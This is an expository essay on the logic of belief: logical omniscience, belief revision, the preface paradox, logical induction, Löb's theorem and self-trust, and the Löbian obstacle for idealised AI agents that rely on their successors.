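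To find where a person's beliefs lie between the two limits, Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had a method for this, based on Veikko Rantala's models of drawing objects from an urn. Each "every" or "some" inside the scope of another requires a further draw, and after a certain number of draws the contents of the urn may change. A person for whom the contents stay fixed for two draws can't be wrong about logical truths that need two nested draws, but may be wrong about ones that need three.

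Jago has two objections to this. First, sentences without "every" or "some" involve no draws, so the person still believes every propositional tautology, including those whose truth tables have 2¹³⁸ lines. Second, nobody has a single level of competence. A mathematician may spend months proving a difficult theorem and then have trouble with a corollary that looks simpler. Jago proposes, roughly, that we ascribe the beliefs that the agent could reach within a stated limit on time or memory. This is similar to Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine, which answers only what it can answer quickly.

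### Whether mistakes about rationality are irrational

Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that rationality sometimes requires people to believe a truth of logic.

He thinks two common objections to requiring logical omniscience are easy to meet. The first is that there are infinitely many logical truths and nobody can have an attitude to them all, but the requirement can be limited to those a person has considered. The second is that some are too obscure, but the requirement can be limited to those that are obvious enough. He takes more seriously a third objection, that logical truths deserve no special treatment. According to this objection, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

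Titelbaum answers that requirements on inference can't be separated from requirements on single sentences. Take the sentence "if every swan is white, then Cygnus is white", where everybody agrees that Cygnus is a swan. Suppose we allow Anna to be only 90 per cent sure of it. She can then be 60 per cent sure that every swan is white but only 50 per cent sure that Cygnus is, which makes her less confident of an obvious consequence than of the claim it follows from. Seeing that Cygnus is white may also no longer count, for her, as evidence that every swan is white. If we want to criticise her for this, we have to expect her to be certain of the "if" sentence.

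The principle she breaks is that we should be at least as confident of a sentence as of anything that entails it. In Titelbaum's example, it would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Yet people do break this principle. Parikh cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about social justice. When asked to rank statements about her by probability, 89 per cent of people put "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This looks like a real mistake, and we can point it out without expecting anybody to be omniscient.

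Titelbaum's main claim, which he calls the Fixed Point Thesis, is more surprising. It is that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes *of* rationality. Most false beliefs are not like this. The European naturalist who believed that every swan was white had misleading evidence and reasoned well from it. According to Titelbaum, nobody can be in that position about what rationality requires, at least where one could know the requirement without relying on observation. (If you misread a rule that somebody has scribbled on a napkin, you have only made a mistake about a napkin.)

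He argues for this from a premise most philosophers accept: it is irrational to hold an attitude you believe rationality forbids.

1. Suppose that Anna's evidence requires her to believe that Cygnus is white, but she believes that rationality forbids this.
2. If she believes that Cygnus is white anyway, she holds an attitude that she thinks is forbidden, which is irrational.
3. If she doesn't, she lacks a belief that her evidence requires, which is also irrational.
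4. So as long as she keeps her belief about what rationality forbids, something in her state of mind is irrational.

The thesis has consequences for disagreement. When two equally sensible people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, most philosophers think both should move towards the middle. Titelbaum thinks whoever assessed the evidence correctly should keep their conclusion.

Step 2 is the questionable one. Suppose that a respected logic teacher tells Anna, wrongly, that modus ponens is unreliable. It is sensible to trust one's teachers, and on most subjects we would excuse her. Titelbaum can soften the verdict because he evaluates states of mind, without judging or blaming the people who have them. He also allows that the requirements might cover only what is obvious enough to the person. Both qualifications make the thesis easier to accept, but it then tells us less about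 people like Anna. The swan machine can't be wrong about its rules, because it has no views about them. The thesis is perhaps most useful as a reminder that good reasoners do have views about reasoning, and can revise how they reason as well as what they conclude.

### Giving something up

Titelbaum writes about the attitudes an agent has at one time. Gilbert Harman's reasons in *Change in View* (1986) for separating logic from the theory of reasoning concern how attitudes change over time. People reason by abandoning beliefs as well as by adding them. "p" and "if p then q" together imply q, but someone who believes both shouldn't necessarily come to believe q, because q may be so implausible that they should stop believing p instead.

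Harman adds that even when the premises are safe, most of their consequences aren't worth believing. "Cygnus is white" implies "Cygnus is white or today is Tuesday", which implies something longer, and so on without end. The swan machine does nothing but derive consequences like these, which would clutter a person's mind to no purpose.

If a keeper brings in Cygnus, a black swan, a visitor who believed that every swan is white will almost certainly drop that belief rather than doubt that Cygnus is a swan or that he is black. Her belief covers millions of birds she has never seen, whereas the keeper has handled Cygnus for years and knows a swan when he sees one, and the light is good enough for her to see the bird's color. The swan machine can only add "Cygnus is not white" to its axioms, which then contradict each other and allow it to derive anything.

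People also hold contradictory beliefs, but they don't end up believing everything. Parikh distinguishes the *incoherent* believer, who denies something that follows from what she accepts, from the *incomplete* believer, who merely fails to accept it. Most of us are both, and being incomplete protects us from the effects of being incoherent. Somebody may agree that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal. These claims contradict each other, so in classical logic they imply any statement, including that pigs fly, but he still won't accept that pigs fly.

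A logician may object that Harman has only shown the limits of one kind of formal system, because there are also formal theories of retraction. The best known is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. To accept a sentence that conflicts with its beliefs, an agent first removes just enough beliefs to resolve the conflict and then adds the new sentence. It chooses which beliefs to remove by their *entrenchment*, which ranks them by how reluctant the agent is to lose them. A simplified version that operates directly on the swan machine's axioms shows how this works.

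1. The new sentence is "Cygnus is not white". The axioms imply that he is white, so one of them has to go.
2. The agent could remove "every swan is white" or "Cygnus is a swan". Removing both would be more than it needs.
3. "Cygnus is a swan" is more entrenched, so the agent removes "every swan is white".
4. It adds "Cygnus is not white", and can now derive "some swan is not white".

This is what the visitor did. Nonmonotonic logics offer another approach. We could replace the first axiom with a default, "any swan that I don't believe to be some other colour is white". After seeing Cygnus, the agent withdraws its conclusion about him but still expects other swans to be white. But Moore's reflective agent, like others of this kind, withdraws only conclusions, never premises, so whoever wrote the premises must have foreseen that they might have exceptions. The visitor hadn't foreseen any, because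 she thought that every swan was white.

So retraction can be formal, and Harman did not show otherwise. His point still holds, because the entrenchment ordering determined which belief to give up in step 3, and that ordering reflects a judgement about swans, keepers and daylight that did not come from any valid rule.

A theorem prover could derive the sentence "after the sighting, the agent no longer believes that every swan is white" from the AGM rules and a given ordering. But this would be a theorem *about* an agent that changes its mind. The prover's own list of theorems would still only grow, so under the assertion definition it would not have given up any belief.

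AGM also does not solve the original problem. Titelbaum notes that it requires some form of logical omniscience, since it treats an agent's beliefs as a deductively closed set. Perlis (1994), in *Logic for a Lifetime*, calls the assumption of omniscience "irreparably out of line" with what any real reasoning agent needs. Perlis links it to a wider failure, which is that fifteen years of formal work on commonsense reasoning had almost no connection with building systems that reason. Doyle (1994), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, blames logic's influence on theories of thinking, which had led researchers to describe changes of mind as odd, nondeductive operations on beliefs they still wrote as sentences of logic.

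### The preface paradox

The failures of closure described so far come from limits on time, memory or attention. The preface paradox, which Makinson posed in 1965, suggests that closure might be wrong even for someone without those limits.

A historian writes a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked each claim and is 99 per cent sure of it, but she writes in the preface that some errors no doubt remain. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.63. It looks reasonable for her to believe each claim and also to deny that they are all true.

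But the 100 claims together imply that they are all true. If we gave them to the swan machine as axioms, it could join them into one long "and" sentence in 99 steps. If we added her remark in the preface as another axiom, it could derive any statement. The historian doesn't draw arbitrary conclusions this way, and she still publishes the book.

Cherniak thinks that whether it is rational to admit that some of one's beliefs are false depends on how many beliefs the admission covers. It is plainly irrational to say "Cygnus is white, and some sentence in this one-sentence list is false", but it is sensible to make the same admission about everything one believes. The table shows how the probability that all the claims in a set are true falls as the number of independent claims rises.

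| Number of claims, each 99 per cent likely | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.05 |

Cherniak explains this by the structure of memory. A person's whole belief set is too large to survey and is stored in separate files, so it very probably contains contradictions already, and adding an admission of error does little further harm. That may be true of whole belief sets, but it can't fully explain the historian's case. Her 100 claims are consistent with one another, she could keep the list on her desk, and the numbers would be the same even if her memory were perfect.

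These figures depend on the claims being independent. If all the claims came from one archive and were false only if the archive was a forgery, they would be either all true or all false, and the probability that all were true would be 99 per cent. If the historian instead knew that an assistant had falsified exactly one claim at random, each claim would still be 99 per cent likely, but the probability that all were true would be zero.

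Those who reject closure usually say that to believe something is to be confident enough of it. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent. The historian then believes each of her claims and the conjunction of any five (95.1 per cent), but not the conjunction of any six (94.1 per cent). She can still safely infer whatever follows from a single belief, because it is at least as probable as that belief. But she can't combine beliefs without limit. Even modus ponens, which has two premises, may lead to a conclusion she doesn't believe. If she is 96 per cent sure of p and 96 per cent sure of "if p then q", she may be only 92 per cent sure of q.

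By this standard she shouldn't deny that the whole book is true, either. The probability that it contains a mistake is 63 per cent, well below 95 per cent, so she should have no opinion. The book would need 299 claims of the same quality before she could believe that it contains a mistake. *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2022) treats consistency and closedness as separate conditions on attitudes, and the two books show why that is useful. Her beliefs about the shorter book are consistent but not closed, while she seems no less reasonable with the longer one, where her beliefs are neither.

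One reply from defenders of closure is that nobody has said why 95 per cent should be enough, and any threshold below 100 leads to the same problem in a long enough book. They may conclude that the historian doesn't strictly believe her claims and is only very confident of them. This saves closure but leaves people with hardly any beliefs, since nobody is completely certain of much about history or swans.

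A better reply is that we use our beliefs together. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe only for light vehicles, and that her lorry is heavy, should combine the two beliefs. If she could always answer "I believe each of them, but not both", it would be impossible to argue with her, and anyone could accept the premises of the four-line proof about Cygnus without being committed to its conclusion. Opponents of closure can say that combining two well-supported beliefs adds very little risk of error, and that proofs remain compelling as long as they use few uncertain premises. This seems right, and it fits how careful people behave. They trust a short argument from things they are sure of, and grow suspicious of a long one in which every step is only very likely.

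We could also follow Jago and say that the historian is committed to the truth of the whole book. Her preface would then acknowledge that she should withdraw a claim but doesn't yet know which one. This is an attractive description of her situation, but such a commitment doesn't make it reasonable for her to *believe* that every claim is true. It therefore doesn't support closure as a requirement on belief.

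### Reasoning without axioms

Some researchers have built formal accounts of belief that do not use proof as the standard. According to Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an axiomatic system is the right tool only when it has true axioms, valid rules, and enough time and memory to settle every question in its domain. Wang thinks these conditions hold only in limited parts of mathematics. Elsewhere, researchers usually repair one weakness of such systems at a time, for instance by adding probabilities or defaults. Wang prefers to assume from the start that knowledge and resources are always insufficient.

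In Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), each belief carries two numbers that summarise the evidence for it. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that is favourable. *Confidence* measures how much evidence there is, and equals w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system has seen 99 swans, all white. Its belief that swans are white has frequency 1 and confidence 99/100. If it then sees a black swan, the frequency falls to 99/100 and the confidence rises slightly, to 100/101. The counterexample doesn't create a contradiction, and because confidence never reaches 1, later observations can always change the belief.

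Wang also changes what "valid" means. In NARS, a rule is valid if the numbers it gives the conclusion properly measure how far the premises support it. NARS therefore allows the form of inference the rival machine used, from "every swan is white" and "Bianca is white" to "Bianca is a swan", but gives the conclusion low confidence, at most one half when k is 1. The conclusion could still be false, since Bianca might be a cat. But a naturalist who sees something large and white on a lake has good reason to wonder whether it is a swan, and under the derivation definition she would be irrational to draw even a tentative conclusion.

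NARS captures some of the most ordinary features of human reasoning. It learns from experience, works to deadlines and can revise any belief. It matches the black swan example less exactly. The visitor rejected "every swan is white" outright after seeing one black swan, while NARS only lowered a number attached to its belief about swans. That belief is closer to "swans are generally white", which the visitor may well still believe.

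The system has no counterpart to the guarantee that a proof provides. Wang's "properly measure" is less definite because it depends on choices such as the value of k, and another designer could defend a different value. Wang would answer that a guarantee is useless to a system that can never meet the conditions for it.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction still uses a theorem prover, but for a different purpose. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, introduced the method in *Logical Induction* (2016). They wanted to know how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical sentences it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

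The usual standard for probabilities is that nobody should be able to use them to make you lose money for certain. Parikh gives the example of Carol, who assigns 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". At her prices, we can buy three tickets from her, each worth $10 if it wins: one on X for $3, one on Y for $3, and one *against* "X or Y" for $2. We pay $8, and at least one ticket must win, so Carol loses at least $2.

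To be safe from every such scheme, an agent would have to notice every logical connection between the sentences it bets on, and so would have to be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and his coauthors therefore protect the agent only from schemes that somebody could feasibly find. The account has these parts:

- A *deductive process* publishes more and more proved sentences, day by day. This is the theorem prover.
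- A *market* sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the agent's degree of belief, so a price of 0.75 means that the agent thinks the sentence 75 per cent likely.
- A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at those prices. It must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it needs on day n grows only as a polynomial in n.
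- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Each day it values its shares in every way that fits what the deductive process has published.

The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is much too slow for practical use.

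Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list several properties that follow from this one condition. In the long run, the prices settle to coherent probabilities. Given enough computing time, logical inductors learn patterns from experience. They also learn to price theorems accurately before the deductive process proves them. Suppose that a simple program lists one theorem a day, and that each takes centuries to prove. If the market kept pricing the day's theorem at 50 cents, a trader using the pattern could buy a share every day, collect a dollar whenever a proof appeared, and profit without limit. So as the days pass, the price of each new theorem must approach $1 long before its proof arrives.

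Mathematicians do something similar when they become convinced of a conjecture after checking many cases, or because it resembles results they have proved. The derivation definition does not cover such opinions. Logical induction also allows for human lapses. On a given day, the market may price "Linda is a feminist bank teller" above "Linda is a bank teller", because the criterion only rules out mispricing that a feasible trader could profit from forever.

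That leniency is also a weakness, because all of these guarantees concern the long run and none sets a deadline by which the prices must be good. A person has to decide today whether to cross the bridge. Logical induction also doesn't help with the case of Smith and his match, since it doesn't determine which questions deserve attention.

The criterion also doesn't help with the black swan. The deductive process never retracts a sentence it has published. If "every swan is white" is one of its axioms, the price of "Cygnus is white" goes to 1 and stays there. If somebody then adds "Cygnus is not white", no way of valuing shares fits everything the process has published. From that day on, no trader can count as making a profit, so any prices satisfy the criterion, much as the derivation definition allowed the contradictory swan machine to print anything.

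## Whether a rational believer can trust its own beliefs

The historian in the preface paradox believes each claim in her book but doubts that all of them are true. Similarly, most people don't suppose that everything they believe is true, but they think their beliefs are fairly coherent, and a contradiction among the important ones would alarm them. An agent has *self-trust* if it believes that its beliefs are true, or at least consistent. Believing that they are true means believing Bp → p ("if I believe p, then p") for every sentence p. Believing that they are consistent means believing not-B⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction, such as "Cygnus is white and Cygnus is not white".

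In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem which implies that a large class of ideal reasoners cannot have either kind of self-trust without contradicting themselves.

### Three conditions on belief

Löb's theorem covers agents that use classical logic, believe whatever follows by modus ponens, and meet three conditions for all sentences p and q:

- *Normality.* If the agent believes p, it believes Bp.
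- *Believed closure.* The agent believes B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq).
- *Believed normality.* The agent believes Bp → BBp.

Smullyan's type 4 reasoners meet all of these conditions. Logicians call them the provability conditions because David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated them for formal proofs, in a 1939 textbook. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why Peano arithmetic satisfies them when B means "has a proof". Normality holds because any proof of p has a code number, and arithmetic can prove that this number codes a proof of p. Given proofs of p → q and of p, we get a proof of q by putting one after the other and adding a line, and arithmetic can describe that operation too. The proof of believed normality is much longer, about a dozen pages, because it repeats the argument for normality inside arithmetic.

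Adding the axioms of Peano arithmetic to the swan machine gives an example, the arithmetical swan machine. Following Marchal, B means provability from all the machine's axioms, including the ones about swans. The machine meets the three conditions, and it is consistent because all its axioms are true in a world with ordinary numbers and one white swan.

### Löb's theorem

The proof requires a sentence k that the agent believes is equivalent to "if I believe k, then p". The diagonal lemma guarantees that arithmetic has such a sentence for every p. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property.

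*Forever Undecided* gets the same effect without arithmetic, on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A patient who has come for a cure trusts his doctor, who has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will. He has no other evidence, and he worries that he may never come to believe it. Then a native tells him that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. Let k be "the native is a knight" and p be "the cure will work". Since the patient believes the rules of the island, he believes that k is true exactly when Bk → p is true.

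Every line below is something the agent believes.

1. k ↔ (Bk → p). (The self-referential sentence.)
2. k → (Bk → p). (From 1.)
3. B(k → (Bk → p)). (From 2, by normality.)
4. Bk → B(Bk → p). (From 3, by believed closure.)
5. Bk → (BBk → Bp). (From 4, by believed closure.)
6. Bk → BBk. (Believed normality.)
7. Bk → Bp. (From 5 and 6.)
8. Bp → p. (The agent's trust in itself about p.)
9. Bk → p. (From 7 and 8.)
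10. k. (From 1 and 9.)
11. Bk. (From 10, by normality.)
12. p. (From 9 and 11.)

The patient might reason, "Suppose I come to believe that he's a knight. Then I'll believe what he told me, and I'll also notice that I believe he's a knight, so I'll believe that the cure will work. If I believe the cure will work, it will. So if I believe he's a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe he's a knight, so the cure will work."

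Löb's theorem gives the general result that any agent of this kind believes p if it believes Bp → p. The converse is trivial, because an agent that believes p also believes "if q, then p" for any q. So the agent trusts itself about p exactly when it already believes p. Smullyan calls such a reasoner *modest*. The arithmetical swan machine believes "if I believe that Cygnus is white, he is white", but only because it believes that Cygnus is white. It has no opinion on whether everything is a swan. If we gave it the axiom "if I believe that everything is a swan, then everything is a swan", with "I" referring to the machine that has this axiom, it would conclude that everything is a swan.

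Moore's reflective agent seems to have more freedom because its language has no sentence like k. When its only premise is Bp → p, it has one stable expansion that contains p and another that doesn't. Adding k ↔ (Bk → p) as a second premise leaves only the expansion with p. If the agent lacked k, it would believe not-Bk, which implies Bk → p and therefore k. If it had k but not p, k wouldn't follow from its premises and its beliefs about what it believes.

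### Belief in one's own consistency

Now let p be the contradiction ⊥. The sentence B⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to not-B⊥, since a sentence that implies a contradiction is false. An agent that believes in its own consistency therefore believes B⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥. So a consistent agent that meets the three conditions and has the self-referential sentences cannot believe that it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to belief.

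The theorem gives us no reason to doubt the agent. We have just seen, from outside the machine, that the arithmetical swan machine is consistent. Its own assertion that it is consistent would not have been good evidence, because an inconsistent machine asserts everything, including its own consistency.

The restriction also prevents a consistent agent of this kind from ever believing, of any sentence, that it doesn't believe it. A contradiction implies every sentence, so the agent believes that if it believed ⊥, it would believe any sentence q. If it believed that it *doesn't* believe q, it could infer that it doesn't believe ⊥, and so that it is consistent. The arithmetical swan machine, for example, has no belief about whether everything is a swan, and it can't assert that it has none. Moore's agent often reports its own ignorance, but this again depends on excluding self-referential sentences.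 If k ↔ not-Bk is among its premises, it has no stable expansion.

A consistent agent can instead believe that it is inconsistent, strange as that is. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom B⊥ is consistent, because otherwise arithmetic could refute B⊥ and thereby prove its own consistency. Yet the extended theory proves that it is inconsistent. Such an agent is unstable in Smullyan's sense, since it believes that it believes ⊥ but doesn't believe ⊥. An agent that is both consistent and *stable* can't believe that it is inconsistent, so it remains undecided about whether it is consistent.

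It can't believe that it is stable either. That may be more surprising, because stability only requires the agent to believe p whenever it believes Bp. Suppose that a modest reasoner believes that it is stable.

1. He believes BB⊥ → B⊥. (His belief in his stability, applied to ⊥.)
2. He believes B⊥. (From 1, by Löb's theorem with B⊥ in place of p.)
3. If he is in fact stable, he believes ⊥. (From 2.)

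So he is either unstable or inconsistent. Other forms of self-knowledge are harmless, and some are unavoidable. For example, Smullyan proves that a modest type 4 reasoner must believe that he is modest. The table sums up the position of a consistent agent to which Löb's theorem applies.

| Property | Can an agent that has it believe that it does? |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | Yes |
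| It is normal | Yes |
| It is modest | Yes, and it must |
| It is consistent | No |
| It is stable | No |
| All its beliefs are true | No |

### Truthful machines and their own code

Löb's theorem depends on a link between the agent's letter B and some description of the agent. Alexander removes this link by studying machines with a letter K, for "I know", that has no definition in arithmetic. Each machine knows arithmetic and basic logic, draws the consequences, and knows nothing false. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence about K only if the machine also knows which program it is, meaning that for some particular number e, it knows that program e lists exactly what it knows.

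Suppose a machine knows this and also knows that whatever it knows is true. Let g be a sentence provably equivalent to "program e never lists g". The machine can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that g is false. Then program e lists g.
2. So I know g. (I know that program e lists exactly what I know.)
3. So g is true. (I know that whatever I know is true.)
4. The supposition in line 1 led to its own denial, so g is true.

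The machine now knows g, so program e lists g. This makes g false, which means the machine knows a falsehood. William Reinhardt published this result in 1986, and the proof above is a version of Alexander's shorter one.

A machine can have either piece of self-knowledge without the other. To define a machine that knows it is truthful, Alexander takes the axioms just described, including "whatever I know is true", and lets the machine know exactly what follows from them. Some program lists these consequences, but none of them identifies that program. Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could even know that it is *some* program, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2018) constructs the other kind of machine, using a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that lets a program refer to its own number. This machine has "program e lists exactly what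 I know" among its axioms but not "whatever I know is true". Alexander proves from outside the system that the machine is truthful, but the machine doesn't know this.

So a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, or it can know exactly which machine it is, but not both.

The same obstacle limits how far machines can endorse one another. In Alexander's terms, one agent *totally endorses* another if it knows that the other is truthful and knows programs that list what the other knows. By Reinhardt's theorem, no agent totally endorses itself. Alexander extends this to chains of agents using ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A program that prints nothing names the ordinal 0, and one that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. Alexander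 measures an agent by the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a name for.

Suppose Anna and Bob are truthful machines, and Anna totally endorses Bob. Anna can write a program that prints every program Bob knows to be a name. She knows that Bob makes no mistakes, so she knows that her program prints only names and is therefore a name itself. The ordinal it names is above every ordinal for which Bob knows a name, so Anna ranks higher than Bob. Every descending series of ordinals is finite, so there is no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next. There are no circles either, because going round one repeatedly would give an infinite chain. Finite chains can have any length, since Alexander describes an infinite series of machines in which each endorses all its predecessors.

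Alexander takes this as a reason to doubt that machines could keep designing more intelligent machines. A designer that knew its creation's code and knew that the creation was truthful would outrank it in intelligence. The argument wouldn't apply to two designers who each kept half of the code secret. It also applies only to a designer that *knows* its creation will never make a mathematical mistake. Engineers who have tested a machine and think it very reliable don't totally endorse it, so the theorem doesn't rule out their building a machine more intelligent than themselves.

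### Schwarz's two paradoxes

All these agents are machines, but Wolfgang Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, argues that the trouble doesn't come from being a machine, so human minds aren't exempt. One of his arguments is the knower paradox, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. We add a predicate K to the language of arithmetic, where KG means that I know the sentence with G's code number. Because K now applies to code numbers, the diagonal lemma directly gives us a sentence about knowledge, without anyone having to know a program.

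1. G ↔ not-KG. (Diagonal lemma.)
2. KG → G. (Whatever I know is true.)
3. KG → not-KG. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Not-KG. (From 3.)
5. G. (From 1 and 4.)

I seem to know the axioms of arithmetic and line 2. I have just followed a proof of G from them, so I should now know G, but line 4 rules that out. Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that I can come to know G by working through its proof. That is hard to accept, and he uses it to cast doubt on Lucas's argument that minds are not machines, which relies on people coming to know a similar sentence from its proof.

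In April 2026 a commenter on Schwarz's post compared the knower paradox with an argument that replaces "I know p" with "p is true, and the sky is blue". The new phrase also implies p, so the same five lines prove a sentence G, and also that it is not the case that G is true and the sky is blue. If we have proved G, then presumably G is true, so the sky isn't blue, but nobody would accept this as a conclusion about the sky. The fault seems to lie in how we handle truth, as in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and the knower paradox may have the same source.

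Schwarz agreed that paradoxes about knowledge are unsurprising for this reason, and said he was interested in belief partly to find a paradox that doesn't depend on the liar. His version for belief doesn't assume that beliefs are true, or that people believe all the consequences of their beliefs. He defines BC(p) as "p follows in Peano arithmetic from things I believe", which is close to what Jago calls a commitment. If a program could list my beliefs, and they are consistent with arithmetic, then BC meets the three conditions and Löb's theorem applies to my commitments. They can't include the sentence not-BC(0 = 1), so my beliefs can't include it either. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a more everyday example, in which if I believe that 1 + 1 = 3 doesn't follow from my mathematical beliefs, then it does follow from them.

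The supposition about a program is needed only for believed normality, and Schwarz sketches a way to replace it with the assumption that I am aware of my beliefs, so that whenever I believe a sentence, I believe that I believe it. If p follows from my beliefs A and C, then I also believe "I believe A" and "I believe C". The proof from A and C to p can be checked in arithmetic. So my beliefs about what I believe imply that p follows from things I believe, as believed normality requires. A mind that no program could match would then face the same limit, if it always knew what it believed.

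Schwarz concluded that a person can't consistently believe their own beliefs to be consistent, and that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are themselves subtly inconsistent. The commenter objected that Schwarz had shown only that a person can't believe a certain very long arithmetical sentence. Imagine a woman whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0, and who also thinks that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. That thought is about her rather than about numbers, and she can have it without believing the arithmetical sentence. Schwarz's argument therefore needs the further assumption that anyone who has the thought also believes the sentence. The commenter doubted this, partly because the sentence might have to list the code numbers of all her arithmetical beliefs. Its own code number would then be larger than any on the list, so it couldn't be one of those beliefs.

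Schwarz acknowledged the gap. He still suspected there was a real paradox, though he wasn't sure how to develop it. Even without one, he found it odd that a person's commitments can't include the sentence, and the commenter agreed that this was surprising.

The gap matters much less for machines. Under the assertion definition, a machine believes sentences, and the arithmetical swan machine has exactly one sentence that expresses its own consistency. We could also let it print the English words "my beliefs are consistent", but unless its rules connected them with B, they would only be marks, like Finney's letter. It is much less clear which sentence, if any, a person's thought corresponds to.

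### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem created a practical difficulty for researchers who design idealised AI agents. Suppose an agent that acts only on what it can prove hands its work to a successor that uses the same logic. The agent can check each step of any proof the successor shows it, but to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, it has to believe in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true. Since the two share a logic, this means believing Bp → p for every p. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent faces the same obstacle in relying on its own future reasoning.

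One reply is to keep the trust outside the logic. The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely formal logic is a poor model of how an agent reasons about a world it lives in, because the agent also has to connect its symbols with things. On this view, the agent's belief that its proofs lead to truths is about that connection, so it is not the kind of claim to prove as a theorem. This is partly right, since we trust the arithmetical swan machine's arithmetic by thinking about what its symbols mean.

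Call the agent's logic L, and let L+ be L plus the extra belief that L is sound. L+ is consistent if L is sound, and an agent that reasons in L+ can rely on any successor that sticks to L. But it can't rely on a successor that also reasons in L+. Adding "L+ is sound" gives a stronger system with the same limitation, and so does each further addition of this kind. Trusting only the successor's proofs in L, whatever else the successor believes, is enough for delegating calculations. But it doesn't give the agent a successor that it trusts and that can do everything the agent can do, which was the original problem. And if the extra belief never affects what the agent infers or does, it is hard to see how having it helps.

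Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, weakens the axioms instead. The most popular logic of belief has not-B⊥ as a theorem and a rule that the agent believes every theorem, so the agent believes that it is consistent. The logic also includes Bp → BBp. Ahrenbach points out that if we allow self-referential sentences, as we should for any agent that reasons like a human, Löb's theorem makes this logic inconsistent. He therefore drops Bp → BBp, so agents may believe something without believing that they believe it. They must still regard it as possible that they *know* whatever they believe. Ahrenbach thinks that requiring them to believe that all their beliefs are knowledge would be too strong, since a realistic agent should be more cautious.

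This is attractive as an account of people, because people do fail to notice some of their beliefs. It doesn't help the arithmetical swan machine, which can *prove* Bp → BBp from what B means and the axioms of arithmetic, and couldn't drop the principle without giving up some of its arithmetic. Ahrenbach's system blocks Löb's proof by removing an axiom, but the half that deals with knowledge still allows the knower paradox, which doesn't use that axiom. The paradox needs only the axiom Kp → p and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and Ahrenbach keeps both. If G ↔ not-KG is a theorem, then so is G, by the five lines above, and the rule gives KG, which contradicts line 4.

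Another option is to replace belief with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues considered an agent that gives probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. They proved that it can know these probabilities almost perfectly, in the sense that whenever its probability for p lies strictly between two fractions, it is certain that it does. The knowledge is not quite perfect because of sentences such as g, which is equivalent to "my probability for g is less than 1". If the agent's probability for g were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of g, which would make the probability 1 after all. The probability must therefore be exactly 1. But then the agent is also certain of what g says, that the probability is less than 1, which is false. Since it is also certain that the probability is greater than 0.9, 0.99 and every other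 fraction below 1, its error is smaller than any positive fraction.

This avoids the problem elegantly, but no program can compute such probabilities. Accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities are also not, by themselves, a reason to trust those probabilities. Logical inductors do better on both counts. A program can compute their probabilities, and they come to defer to their own later probabilities, though only in the long run.

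### Human self-trust

When people say that they trust their own judgement, they usually mean that most of their beliefs are true, or that they aren't badly confused. The theorems don't forbid either claim. A deductively closed agent can't consider itself only mostly consistent, because a single contradiction would make it believe every sentence. People can, as the historian honestly does in the preface.

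People also don't know their own code. If they are machines, they may be in the position of Carlson's machine, which can know that it is truthful because it doesn't know which machine it is. But ordinary language lets us refer to our own beliefs without any code. Let S be the sentence "if I believe S, then Santa Claus exists". Someone who met the three conditions, and who was sure that whatever she believed was true, could follow Löb's twelve lines and end up believing in Santa Claus. The swan machine would have printed line 12, but nobody comes to believe in Santa Claus this way, and most people who hear the argument decide that something must be wrong with it, even if they can't say what. Harman would call their response good reasoning.

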